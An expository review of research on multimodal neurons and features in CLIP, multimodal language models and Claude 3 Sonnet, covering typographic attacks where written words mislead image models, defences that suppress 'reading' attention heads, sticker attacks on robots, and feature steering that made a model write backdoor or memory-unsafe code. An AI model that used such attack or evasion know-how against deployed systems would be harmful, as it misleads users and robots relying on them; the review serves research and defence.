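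When "iPod" was written eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. For a photograph of a chihuahua, the model's first choice was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After "pizza" was written on the picture, the model gave "pizza" 83.7%, "pretzel" 2%, "Chihuahua" 1.5% and "broccoli" 1.2%. "Pretzel" and "broccoli" ranked above every other breed of dog, although neither word was written on the picture. The word "pizza" seems to have activated something about food in general, as one would expect from topic-like neurons.

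CLIP can also classify pictures without a trained classifier on top. In this zero-shot mode, it compares the picture with a caption for each category and picks the most similar caption. Goh and colleagues tested this mode on the Stroop task from psychology, in which people must name the colour a word is printed in when the word itself names a different colour. People slow down and make more mistakes on such words. CLIP had a very high error rate on them, and it has no way to take more time over harder items.

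### Does CLIP confuse the word with the thing?

There are two possible explanations for these attacks. CLIP may have merged the word and the object so thoroughly that it can't tell them apart, or it may read the word as a word and count it as evidence because visible text helped it find the right caption during training. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest how the second could happen. Text on products and signs often appears next to the thing it names, so a model that matches a photograph of a tin of peas with its caption can use the peas, the label or both. On this view, CLIP matches a dog labelled "pizza" with a pizza caption because training pictures containing that word usually had something to do with pizza, not because it mistakes the dog for one.

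Materzyńska and colleagues first tested whether the image encoder links written words with scenes. Using only that encoder, they matched photographs with pictures of category names, for example a playground with the printed word "playground". It matched the right name to 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of those in Places 365, a collection of scenes. Chance is below 0.3% for both, so the link exists, but it is much weaker than the link to real captions, which gave 56.7% and 37.3%.

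A further experiment tested whether CLIP can read unfamiliar words. Given a picture of a string, CLIP had to find the same string among 20,000 text strings. It succeeded for 76.4% of real words and 61.8% of random letter sequences. Random sequences don't name anything, so CLIP must be able to read letters without linking them to an object.

Finally, they tried to separate the two abilities. They trained a matrix that projects CLIP's 512-number embeddings into a smaller space. The training data were photographs, their labels, pictures of words, the same words as typed text, and photographs with the words written on them. One version, "forget to spell", moves a photograph's embedding closer to those of its label and its copy with writing on it, and moves the embeddings of written words away from those of their typed forms. The other, "learn to spell", does the reverse. A penalty keeps the matrix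 close to orthogonal, so that it selects directions from the embedding without distorting them much.

The "learn to spell" projection kept only 64 dimensions and recognised real words more accurately than the full embedding (91.9% against 76.3%), but its accuracy at recognising objects fell to 0.2%. The "forget to spell" projection kept 256 dimensions, and its accuracy at matching written words with typed ones fell from 76.3% to 1.4%. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%.

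Much of the reading and much of the seeing therefore lie in different directions, which counts against a complete merger. However, separating them lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%. That could mean that some directions serve both purposes, or only that removing half of the dimensions loses information about objects.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) gives another argument against a complete merger. The defence learns one extra token, placed before the category name in the text prompt, and leaves both encoders unchanged. The token is trained to counteract the attacks while keeping the original meaning of the words. With it, accuracy on real attack photographs rose from 46.8% to 63.1%, while average accuracy over ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.5%. Because the image embeddings were the same with and without the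 token, they must already have contained the information about the object, which the ordinary prompts failed to pick out.

### The attention heads that read

More recent studies try to locate where the written word enters the image encoder's computation. They use CLIP models with vision transformers, which split an image into patches. Attention heads copy information between positions, and a special position called the class token collects the information that becomes the image embedding.

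Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, wrote wrong labels on ImageNet photographs and trained simple classifiers on the class token after every layer to name either the object or the written label. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on the written label was low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half and reached more than 99% at the end. To find the attention heads responsible, they printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the picture fell on the text. In the smallest model, a few heads had much higher shares than the rest, all in the second half of the network. The head with the highest share also paid more attention to ordinary photographs that contained a watermark or a copyright notice.

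The defence, also called Dyslexify, goes through the heads from the highest score down and blocks each one from writing to the class token if doing so helps against attacks. It stops when blocking the next head would lower ordinary accuracy by a percentage point or more. It blocked at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Across five model sizes, accuracy on the attacked ImageNet photographs rose by 17 to 22 points, and ordinary accuracy on the same 100 categories never fell by more than 0.7 points. The largest loss elsewhere was 1.7 points, on aircraft types. In a separate test, the researchers varied how much these heads attended to the picture. The attack worked better when the heads attended to it more, so the heads cause at least part of the effect.

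Hufe and colleagues needed labelled photographs. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* gets by with almost none. It trains a dictionary for each head and scores its features in two ways. One score is the average similarity of the images that activate a feature, which is low for a feature that responds to any text. The other measures how far text patches drive the feature. If $a_j$ is the head's attention to patch $j$ and $g_j$ the amount of the feature in that patch, the influence of the patch is

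$$a_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k a_k g_k\Big)$$

A patch counts if the head attends to it and it carries more of the feature than the average patch. In late layers, the two scores mostly picked out the same heads. The study compared the defences on five CLIP models, and the table shows the average accuracies in percent. The last three columns show results for collections of real photographs with misleading words, and the middle one of these is for the 180 photographs from 2022.

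| Defence | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | 2022 photographs | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Learned prompt token | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by text influence | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| The same, only when a head is unusually active | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 |

Each of these defences lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than half a point, but none raises accuracy on attacked pictures to the level the models reach on ordinary ones. Neuron 1330 belongs to a convolutional network, which has no attention heads before its final pooling step, so these results don't show how the word reaches that neuron. The results also don't show how well the defences would withstand a determined attacker. Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defence, because no gradient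 leads from the model's output to the choice of a word, but they warn that someone could design text to draw more attention from the heads they found. An attacker could also try many words and positions.

Typographic attacks can also affect medical models. Hufe and colleagues found that written labels lowered the accuracy of melanoma detection by up to 22% in a CLIP model adapted for skin lesions. Their defence recovered most of the loss.

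### Multimodal language models

Many multimodal language models use a CLIP image encoder, so they might inherit the weakness. The broadest measurement is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Nine people took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each beside a handwritten note with an unrelated word. As a control, the team painted over the writing in the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50%.

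Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the writing was visible. Computer-printed words on the same notes caused a drop of 36 points, so tests with artificial text may overstate the danger somewhat. OpenAI's original CLIP models did especially badly. The accuracy of ViT-L/14 at the higher input resolution fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, which means it chose the written word about twice as often as the object.

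The number of parameters made no noticeable difference, but the training data did. The same architecture scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the attacked pictures when trained on different datasets. One dataset contained only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches, and the model trained on it scored 71.2%, against 88.7% for the unfiltered version. This is probably because CLIP gives high ratings to pictures whose visible text repeats the caption, so the filter kept more of them. The result fits the explanation that CLIP learned to read because reading helped it find captions.

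The multimodal language models answered a written question with the same two options:

| Model | Accuracy with the writing covered (%) | Accuracy with the writing visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
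| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The two LLaVA models use the same image encoder, the OpenAI model that scored 33.9% on its own. With a 34-billion-parameter language model added, the system was right on 84.9% of the attacked pictures. The encoder's output must therefore still contain much information about the object, and the larger language model makes better use of it. LLaVA uses the encoder's patches, not the final embedding, so it may also receive information that CLIP's own classification discards. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models also did better on tests of reading text in images, so resisting the attack doesn't seem to require reading less well.

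Model size does not fully explain the differences, since Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the much smaller LLaVA 34B. In a preliminary experiment, the team gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted the attacks better, but LLaVA did not clearly become more robust, and its overall performance fell. The team used only English words and, for the main results, one simple prompt. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

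Work from 2026 suggests the problem persists in at least some current systems. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) look for reading heads without training a dictionary. They draw random directions in each head's small activation space and keep those that respond most strongly to text patches. If a single random direction is good enough with probability $p$, then $\log(1-P)/\log(1-p)$ draws are enough to find one with probability $P$. With $p$ at 1%, 459 draws give a 99% chance. Many multimodal language models don't use a class token, so Liu and colleagues switch the heads off completely in these models. They report that several recent models became substantially better at answering questions about pictures with misleading text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) applies the attack to household robots, using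 printed stickers that anyone could leave on an object the robot is supposed to pick up.

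## Language models trained only on text, then given images

The LLaVA models process images with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, so CLIP's output already links pictures to words before reaching the language model. To remove that link, some researchers connect an image encoder trained without text to a language model trained only on text, and train just a small layer between them on both images and text. If a neuron in such a language model responds to pictures of horses, its weights were learned from text alone.

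*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) introduced Frozen, an early system that fed the output of an image encoder into a language model. During training, the language model stayed fixed, and error signals passed back through it to update the encoder. The combined system could use facts that the language model had learned from text. But the encoder had learned to suit that particular language model, so Frozen's success is weak evidence that separately trained networks represent things alike.

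### One linear layer between two networks

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested this more directly by leaving both networks unchanged. They used GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, and trained only a linear layer between it and an existing image encoder. If the encoder describes part $j$ of a picture with the vector $i_j$, the layer computes

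$$x_j = P\, i_j$$

and GPT-J receives $x_j$ at a position where it would normally receive the embedding of a typed word. The team trained $P$ on a captioning task. Because $P$ can only mix the encoder's numbers in fixed proportions, it can't do much interpreting of its own. If GPT-J can still describe the picture, the two networks must organise what they represent in similar ways.

The team compared image encoders trained with different amounts of language. BEIT learned by predicting hidden parts of images, NFRN50 by sorting photographs into ImageNet categories, and CLIP from captions. In the table, CIDEr-D measures how well a caption for an everyday photograph agrees with human captions, giving more weight to informative words. The last column shows how often the caption named the right animal, across about 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animals.

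| Image encoder | Learned from | Caption score (CIDEr-D) | Animal named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 54.9 | 59 |
| NFRN50 | Images with category labels | 36.2 | 43 |
| BEIT | Images only | 22.3 | 13 |
| NFRN50 with random weights | Nothing | 4.8 | 0.4 |

BEIT did much worse than CLIP but much better than an untrained encoder. When a caption named the wrong animal, that animal was on average equally close to the right one in a standard taxonomy for BEIT and CLIP (0.80 for both). BEIT seems to give GPT-J information like "small furry woodland animal", but not enough to identify the animal. Extra training on image classification raised BEIT's caption score from 22.3 to 51.0, so BEIT probably did worse because it hadn't been trained on named categories.

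Captions can also make such a system seem better at recognising images than it is. Merullo and colleagues point out that a language model that recognises a beach may mention a sandcastle it never detected. Answering questions about pictures is a stricter test, which BEIT failed. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 31.7% of questions correctly using BEIT's output and 37.0% without any picture.

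*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) suggests why such a simple layer can work. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of Wikipedia captions resembled vision models' representations of the matching images. This result compares whole networks, so it doesn't show whether any single neuron plays the same role for pictures and words.

### Where pictures become words

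Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for multimodal neurons in GPT-J combined with BEIT. BEIT divides a picture into 196 patches. GPT-J receives one vector for each patch, followed by the words "A picture of", which it continues as a caption. They describe the captions from BEIT as on par with those from CLIP, but this doesn't match the scores above. The neurons they found therefore explain captions that are often only roughly right.

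The team first tested whether the linear layer already turns patches into words. They took 1,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions and object outlines, and replaced each vector from the linear layer with the five closest entries in GPT-J's vocabulary. For a picture of a snowboarder, the words for one patch included "heels", "merits", "flames" and "platform". They then used CLIPScore, a similarity score computed by CLIP, to measure how well the words fitted the pictures. Words from the linear layer scored 19.17 and words from random vectors scored 19.22, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-J's captions scored 23.62, and nouns from the human captions scored 27.89.

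When a picture shows a horse, the linear layer's output vectors must contain information about the horse, or GPT-J could not write about it. But the vectors don't resemble the word "horse" or any other particular word, and GPT-J translates the information into word meanings internally. The test only looks for the nearest words, so a more elaborate way of decoding the vectors might find meaning in them sooner.

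To find out where the translation happens, the team examined GPT-J's feed-forward blocks. There is one in each of the 28 layers, with 16,384 neurons, which makes about 459,000 neurons in total. A block computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}\,h)$$

where $h$ is the vector at one position and GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. For each neuron, $W_{\text{in}}$ contains a vector that determines what activates it, and $W_{\text{out}}$ contains a vector that the neuron adds to the model's running total when it is active.

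The team scored each neuron by its contribution to the first noun of the caption. If $y_c$ is the model's score for the noun $c$ before conversion into a probability, and $Z_k$ is the value of neuron $k$ at a patch, the contribution is

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

The derivative estimates how much $y_c$ changes when $Z_k$ changes a little. Multiplying it by $Z_k$ estimates how much $y_c$ would fall if the neuron were switched off. The estimate is rough because it assumes that $y_c$ changes in proportion to the change in $Z_k$, but a single backward pass gives the estimate for every neuron.

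The team inferred each neuron's meaning from the words it promotes. GPT-J has a matrix that turns its final vector into a score for every word. The team applied this matrix to the neuron's own vector in $W_{\text{out}}$ and took the highest-scoring words. For unit 2019 in layer 14, these include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the top neurons gave lists made up mostly of English words, and the team judged the meanings of only those neurons.

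The lists matched the pictures better than chance, with a CLIPScore of 23.43 against 21.74 when the team paired them with the wrong pictures. On BERTScore, which compares the lists with the human captions, the advantage was small (0.385 against 0.363). The lists were also imprecise. For one photograph, the twenty top-scoring entries included neurons that promote "birds", "aircraft", "boats" and "whales".

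Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10, so the translation takes place early in GPT-J, but after the linear layer. For 12 kinds of object, the image patches that activated these neurons matched COCO's outline of the object better than the patches that activated random neurons from the same layers. The team also chose the 20 neurons that contributed most often for each of ten ImageNet categories and found that, on new pictures, they were most active on their own category. This helps rule out neurons that fire on any image, although ten categories is a small sample.

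Finally, the team switched neurons off, starting with those that contributed most. With 6,400 neurons off, about 1.4% of the total, the probability of the noun fell by 80% on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons hardly changed it. Some captions changed with far fewer neurons off. "A man and his horse" became "the soldiers on the road" after 100 neurons, and "a dog with a cat" became "a tiger and a tiger" after 800. Neither caption changed with up to 6,400 random neurons off.

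The fall in probability was expected, because the team had ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on exactly that word. The new captions are more informative because they remained grammatical and often moved to something related, which suggests that the neurons carry content and not general language ability. But with all 6,400 neurons turned off, a caption about a cake no longer fit this pattern and became "the day".

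### A shared concept or an output unit for a word

A neuron that promotes "horse" when the picture shows a horse may only help produce the word. Schwettmann and colleagues scored neurons by how much they contributed to a word and labelled them by the words they promote, so both steps depend on the output. A multimodal concept feature in the strict sense would also have to respond to "horse" as a text token, and they did not record how the neurons respond to typed words. They claim only that the neurons translate what an image shows into language.

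Because GPT-J's weights were frozen, unit 2019 learned its connection with horses from text and must have had some use in text before any picture reached it. But that use could have been to raise the probability of horse words when one was likely to come next. The linear layer's training favors any input that makes GPT-J write the right caption, so the layer may have learned to activate the units that produce the right words. It's also possible that pictures activate the unit through some component of the vector $h$ that text rarely produces.

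The neurons were active at the image patches that show the object, often about twenty layers before the end of the network, so attention has to carry their effect to the position where GPT-J writes the caption. This suggests that they label what a patch shows rather than only perform the last step in producing a word. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a language model computes a prediction at every position, and a unit that prepares the word "horse" could also become active at a patch.

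The word lists also suggest that the units represent something broader than a single word. "Racing" and "ridden" are related to horses but don't mean "horse", much as the topic neurons in CLIP cover things related to their central example. A topic unit could still be on the output side, since text about horses tends to contain all of these words.

### Neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, studied two multimodal language models that people use for practical tasks. These models separate text training from image training less cleanly than GPT-J with BEIT does, because both use image encoders that learned from captions, and LLaVA's training also adjusts the language model on images.

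Their method needs no gradients. In a transformer, the final vector is the sum of what all the layers have added, and the score of a word is the product of this sum with the word's own vector. The score therefore splits into separate terms, with one for every neuron:

$$s_{i,t} = o_i\,(w_i\cdot v_t)$$

Here $o_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at the last position before the model writes the word $t$, $w_i$ is the neuron's vector in $W_{\text{out}}$, and $v_t$ is the word's vector. The method counts only a neuron's direct effect on the word, not its effect through later layers. The method mostly found neurons in the higher layers. For a picture of a church in the snow, the top neuron in LLaVA promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche".

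Pan's team tested whether the same neurons are picked out when an object moves to another part of the image. For 1,000 pictures from SBU Captions, a collection from the photo site Flickr, they shuffled the image patches before the language model received them, then compared the top neurons for each noun before and after. In their example, most of the neurons stayed the same, and on average more did so than with the 2023 gradient method. This is a weak test of whether neurons follow an object. The encoder had already processed the whole picture before the shuffle, so each patch vector still contained information about its original surroundings. The team also compared only nouns that appeared in both captions, and for a given noun, each neuron's factor $w_i\cdot v_t$ is the same before and after the shuffle.

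The test across pictures is more convincing. The team took five pictures whose captions shared a noun and counted how many of the top 100 neurons were the same for all five. The share was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP. With the gradient method, it was mostly under 10% in LLaVA and under 30% in InstructBLIP. Different pictures of the same thing do activate some of the same neurons, but the fixed factor also raises the overlap, because a neuron that strongly promotes "dog" needs only moderate activity to rank high for every picture of a dog.

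The specificity test is the least informative. In LLaVA, the top neurons contributed 2.333 on average to ten related words and 0.014 to ten random ones. But Pan and colleagues chose as related words the ones each neuron promotes most, so the large gap follows almost entirely from that choice. The test doesn't measure whether the neurons stay inactive for pictures of other things, as selectivity requires.

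Their heatmaps are more directly relevant to the output-word objection. In an example from LLaVA, the neurons found at the last position were also active over the patches that showed the object. The team could not draw such maps for InstructBLIP because that model condenses a picture into 32 vectors that don't correspond to places in it.

In the editing experiment, the team changed the vectors $w$ of the top neurons so that they would promote a different word. To replace the old word $v_0$ with the new word $v_1$, they searched for a change $\Delta w$ that minimises

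$$o\,\big((w+\Delta w)\cdot v_0-(w+\Delta w)\cdot v_1\big)+\beta\,\lVert\Delta w\rVert$$

The first part is small when the neuron favours the new word over the old one, and the second limits the size of the change. Before the edits, InstructBLIP described a picture as a white cat sleeping in a tree. After the edits, it replaced the cat with a monkey, a clock or a computer, depending on the target word, as in "a white computer sleeping in a tree".

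The last caption supports the objection. It has a computer sleeping in a tree, so the model evidently still had the information that the picture showed a sleeping animal. The edit changed the noun but not the rest of the scene, as expected if the neurons are close to the output and mainly choose the word. LLaVA's captions fitted the new noun better, with the iPhone "lying on a tree stump", but LLaVA may only have continued sensibly from the word it had just written.

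An edit to LLaVA's neurons, made using one photograph to change "bird" to "cat", also led the model to describe a bird in a different photograph as a cat. Its caption for a river without birds did not change. These individual examples can't show how often an edit works, but they do show that the neurons are part of the path from the picture to the word, because changing them changed the word.

### Removing the object from the picture

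Both methods start from the word the model is about to write. In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) started from the picture instead. They used MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to the seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2. For a picture of a bear, they used software to make a copy with the bear replaced by plausible background. They ran both versions through the model and kept the neurons whose activation at the image positions differed by more than a threshold. They then used gradients to remove neurons that had no influence on the word "bear" in the caption.

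The researchers then added large random values to the chosen neurons' activations at the image positions and had the model caption the pictures again. The test covered 30 kinds of object, with three pictures of each. Suppression is the share of captions that no longer mentioned the target object. Retention is the share of captions for other objects that still mentioned those objects.

| Way of choosing neurons | Suppression | Retention | Mean |
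|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score (2023) | 0.746 | 0.374 | 0.560 |
| Direct contribution to the word (2023) | 0.372 | 0.735 | 0.554 |
| Two-stage filtering (2025) | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.734 |

The gradient method removed the target object about as well as the two-stage method but damaged many other captions, turning some into gibberish. With the two-stage method, the caption for the bear described "a large, dark-haired man standing on a rocky outcropping", which keeps the setting and some of the bear's appearance. This comparison is better evidence of selectivity than Pan's specificity test because it measures the effect on other objects.

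Sato and Takagi conclude that the neurons chosen by direct contribution are not strongly related to any particular knowledge. Their layer counts suggest another explanation for these neurons' low suppression score. The neurons were heavily concentrated in the final layer, and the model predicts the next word from the last position only, so noise at the image positions in that layer can't change the caption. The low score therefore reflects where the neurons act and doesn't show that they are unrelated to the object. The comparison also scored the neurons at the image positions, whereas Pan's team had scored them at the last position.

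The two-stage neurons were mostly in the middle and later layers, and they promote different kinds of words. One bicycle neuron promotes "ride", "rode" and "horse", which looks like a concept connected with riding. Another promotes "bi", "cy" and "cycle". For pizza, one neuron promotes "bread" and "Baker", and another promotes "p" and "pp". This last neuron is probably helping to spell a word, even though it became more active when a pizza was in the picture. The output-word objection therefore seems right for some of these neurons and doubtful for others, and calling them all "multimodal neurons" hides this difference.

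The study is limited to one model, and the researchers set both thresholds by hand for each object. They also kept only pictures where the caption mentioned the object for the original but not for the painted-over copy, so the results come from cases where the model and the editing software both worked well.

### Later work and the missing measurement

Later studies have done more to extend these methods than to test the objection. Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, propose another way to trace outputs to neurons. They report "cross-modal invariance" as a property of the neurons they find and also use the method to edit models. Pan's team had named the focus on single neurons as a limitation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, examine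 several together. They improved a model's answers to questions about pictures by adjusting the neurons' activations, which is further evidence that such neurons affect the output.

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compares text-only models with models that accept images. More than half of the neurons that were most active during multi-step inference were the same in both, and amplifying the shared neurons had consistent effects on concepts in the output. Some overlap is expected if a vision-language model was built from a text model and kept many of its weights. Because the study examines reasoning steps, it can't show whether a neuron for horses responds to both pictures of horses and the word "horse".

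A direct test of whether a neuron represents horses or only promotes the word "horse" would record its response to horse pictures and to typed sentences about horses, including sentences where the next word isn't a horse word. It would then switch the neuron off and measure how well the model answers typed questions about horses whose answers don't contain the word. Performance should drop if the neuron represents the concept, but change little if it only promotes the word. Experiments that train a dictionary of features on text and then run it on images provide part of this evidence, because they label a feature by the text that activates it, not by the words it promotes.

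## Features in Claude that respond to text, photographs and drawings written as code

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries on text alone and then ran them on images. They used Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized Anthropic model then available to the public, which accepts both text and images. Many features responded to the same thing in writing and in pictures.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

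The team trained three sparse autoencoders, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total that each layer adds to. Abstract features seemed most likely to appear in the middle, because the first layers of a language model encode little beyond the current word and the last ones mainly encode the next word. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than a layer of neurons, so the autoencoders take less compute to train.

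The team trained the dictionaries on text that resembled part of Sonnet's own training text, with no images and no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with the public. After training, the team counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over ten million tokens of text. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves about 12 million live features in the largest. Anthropic identifies each feature by its dictionary and an arbitrary number, so 34M/31164353 is a feature in the largest dictionary.

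### The Golden Gate Bridge in words and in a photograph

Feature 34M/31164353 responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the text that activates it most strongly refers to the bridge, and it responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The team used ratings from Claude 3 Opus to measure the selectivity of this feature and three others, which concern neuroscience, transport infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The team picked these four because their meanings were simple enough to rate automatically, so the scores don't represent the dictionaries as a whole. The ratings covered only text, although the team reports that all four features also fire on relevant images.

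As a basic check on sensitivity, the team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in brackets, since the feature might otherwise have responded to the English name. In every sentence, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature, so it doesn't depend on English spelling or even on the Latin alphabet. But the first sentence of an encyclopedia article names and describes its subject, which makes it about the easiest kind of mention to detect. The check doesn't show whether the feature would also respond to an indirect mention, such as a passing remark about the red bridge in the fog.

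The team then worked in the opposite direction, starting from a photograph of the bridge and listing the features it activated. The raw list was of little use because some features fire strongly on many pictures, whatever they show. The researchers therefore discarded every feature that was also active on an image of the singer Taylor Swift. The table compares the top remaining features with those that ranked highest on the word "Bridge" in the typed phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge".

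| Rank | On the typed word "Bridge" | On a photograph of the bridge, after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Golden Gate Bridge (34M/31164353) | The Golden Gate Bridge (34M/31164353) |
| 2 | The word "bridge" in several languages | Places and things in San Francisco, and the city's phone numbers |
| 3 | Words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate" | Places and things in San Francisco, and the city's phone numbers |
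| 4 | "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, across languages | Landmarks and nature trails |
| 5 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square | (not reported) |

The same feature comes first in both columns, and no other feature appears in both. Three of the other four features for the typed word concern wording, such as the word "bridge" itself or phrases with "Golden Gate". A photograph contains no wording, and none of these three is near the top of its list. The other features in the right-hand column concern the place. This pattern would be expected if the model processes spelling and subject matter separately and a photograph triggers only the processing of subject matter.

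The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, even though the test used a single photograph. If a picture activated features at random, this feature would have about a one in 12 million chance of ranking first among all the working features. The next three features also fit the picture, so the result doesn't depend on one match.

The Taylor Swift image is a limited control. It rules out features that fire on any image, but not features for water, open sky or large structures, because a picture of a singer has little in common with a landscape. Pictures of the Brooklyn Bridge or another red suspension bridge would have tested whether the feature responds specifically to the Golden Gate Bridge. Some response to them would be unsurprising, since similar bridges activate the feature weakly in text.

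### Why it matters that the dictionary learned from text

Suppose that reading about the bridge adds a vector $a$ to Sonnet's running total, and that seeing the bridge adds a vector $b$. A dictionary feature with encoder weights $w$ and threshold term $c$ then has the activations

$$f(\text{text}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot a + c), \qquad f(\text{photograph}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot b + c)$$

where $c$ is usually negative, so that the feature stays off unless the first term is large. Training on text adjusts $w$ to detect $a$ and takes no account of $b$. If $b$ were unrelated to $a$, $w\cdot b$ would be close to zero and the feature would stay off when the model saw the bridge. The feature fired, so the photograph must have moved Sonnet's activations in a direction that the feature had learned from text.

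A dictionary trained on both text and images would give weaker evidence. Even if Sonnet represented a concept along completely separate directions, $a$ for text and $b$ for images, the autoencoder could learn weights close to $a+b$, which respond to both. Training on text alone doesn't push the weights toward $b$, so the overlap has to come from Sonnet.

The overlap can still be partial. A feature fires whenever $w\cdot b$ exceeds the threshold, which can happen even when $b$ is at a wide angle to $a$, if $b$ is large enough. Most of what Sonnet represents about a photograph might lie in directions that text rarely uses, and a dictionary trained on text would miss it. Templeton and colleagues report how much of the text activations the reconstructions explain but give no such figure for images, so the paper doesn't show how much of a picture the features describe.

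The formula also suggests a possible reason why some features fire on almost any picture. If all images share a common component $m$, the activation for the bridge becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot m + w\cdot b + c)$. Any feature for which $w\cdot m$ alone exceeds the threshold will fire on every image, whatever its meaning in text. Goh and colleagues found a similar problem in CLIP, whose representations of pictures of words were similar until the team subtracted their average. Some features that fire on almost any picture may instead represent something real that pictures have in common, such as being a picture.

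The result also doesn't show how the overlap arose. GPT-J's weights were trained only on text, whereas Sonnet had already learned to process images before the team examined it. Training on images may have taught Sonnet to represent pictures in the directions it uses for text, or the two kinds of representation may have been similar from the start.

Anthropic's researchers are interested in the result partly for safety reasons. They would like to use features to check whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well afterwards, which requires the features to keep their meaning on inputs unlike the dictionary's training data. Images are an extreme case of such inputs. The team calls the result a cause for optimism but warns that it is very preliminary.

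### Hidden cameras and unsafe code

A feature for a bridge could depend mainly on appearance, because the bridge looks much the same in every photograph. But two features that the team examined for their relevance to safety respond to ideas with no single appearance.

Feature 34M/1385669 fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways around a computer system's normal protection. It also fires on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (devices or programs that secretly record typing) and jewellery with a hidden USB drive. Feature 1M/570621 responds to security vulnerabilities in code, general discussion of them, and images of people bypassing security measures. The team found it by training a simple classifier on feature activations to tell secure code from vulnerable code.

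These pictures share no shape or colour, and none shows a backdoor in a program. The team's label for the first feature may therefore be too narrow, and "something that secretly gives access or records information" fits both the text and the pictures better. Testing a feature on images can improve a label based on text, because the images include cases that the text examples left out.

However, an advertisement for a keylogger usually contains words, which Sonnet can read, so the feature may be responding to the text in that image, much as CLIP's finance neuron responds to "$$$". A picture of a hidden camera without a caption would be better evidence that the model recognised the idea from what the picture shows. The team could have tested this by covering any writing in the pictures, as Westerhoff and colleagues did with their handwritten notes.

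Both features also affect what the model writes. With the unsafe-code feature set to five times its observed maximum, Sonnet wrote a short C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. Without this change, it wrote the program correctly. Activating the backdoor feature made it write code that opens a network port and passes on whatever a user sends, using a variable named "socket_backdoor". The backdoor feature therefore links pictures of hidden cameras with the writing of malicious code, although the team tested its response to images and its effect on code separately.

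### What the image tests leave open

Templeton and colleagues state that many features are multimodal but don't say how many. The paper discusses how only about half a dozen features respond to images, using pictures from a collection the team assembled by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Anthropic's public summary describes the features for cities, people, chemical elements and other entities as multimodal and multilingual in general, which is a broader claim than the published tests support.

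Researchers could estimate the share of multimodal features by drawing 200 working features at random, labeling each one from text, and showing the model photographs of its concept alongside photographs of related things. A sample of that size would give the share to within about seven percentage points. The test would have to exclude features that respond to things nobody can photograph, such as the second item in a typed list or a particular element of Python code. This is another reason to be careful with the word "many", since its meaning depends on which features one counts.

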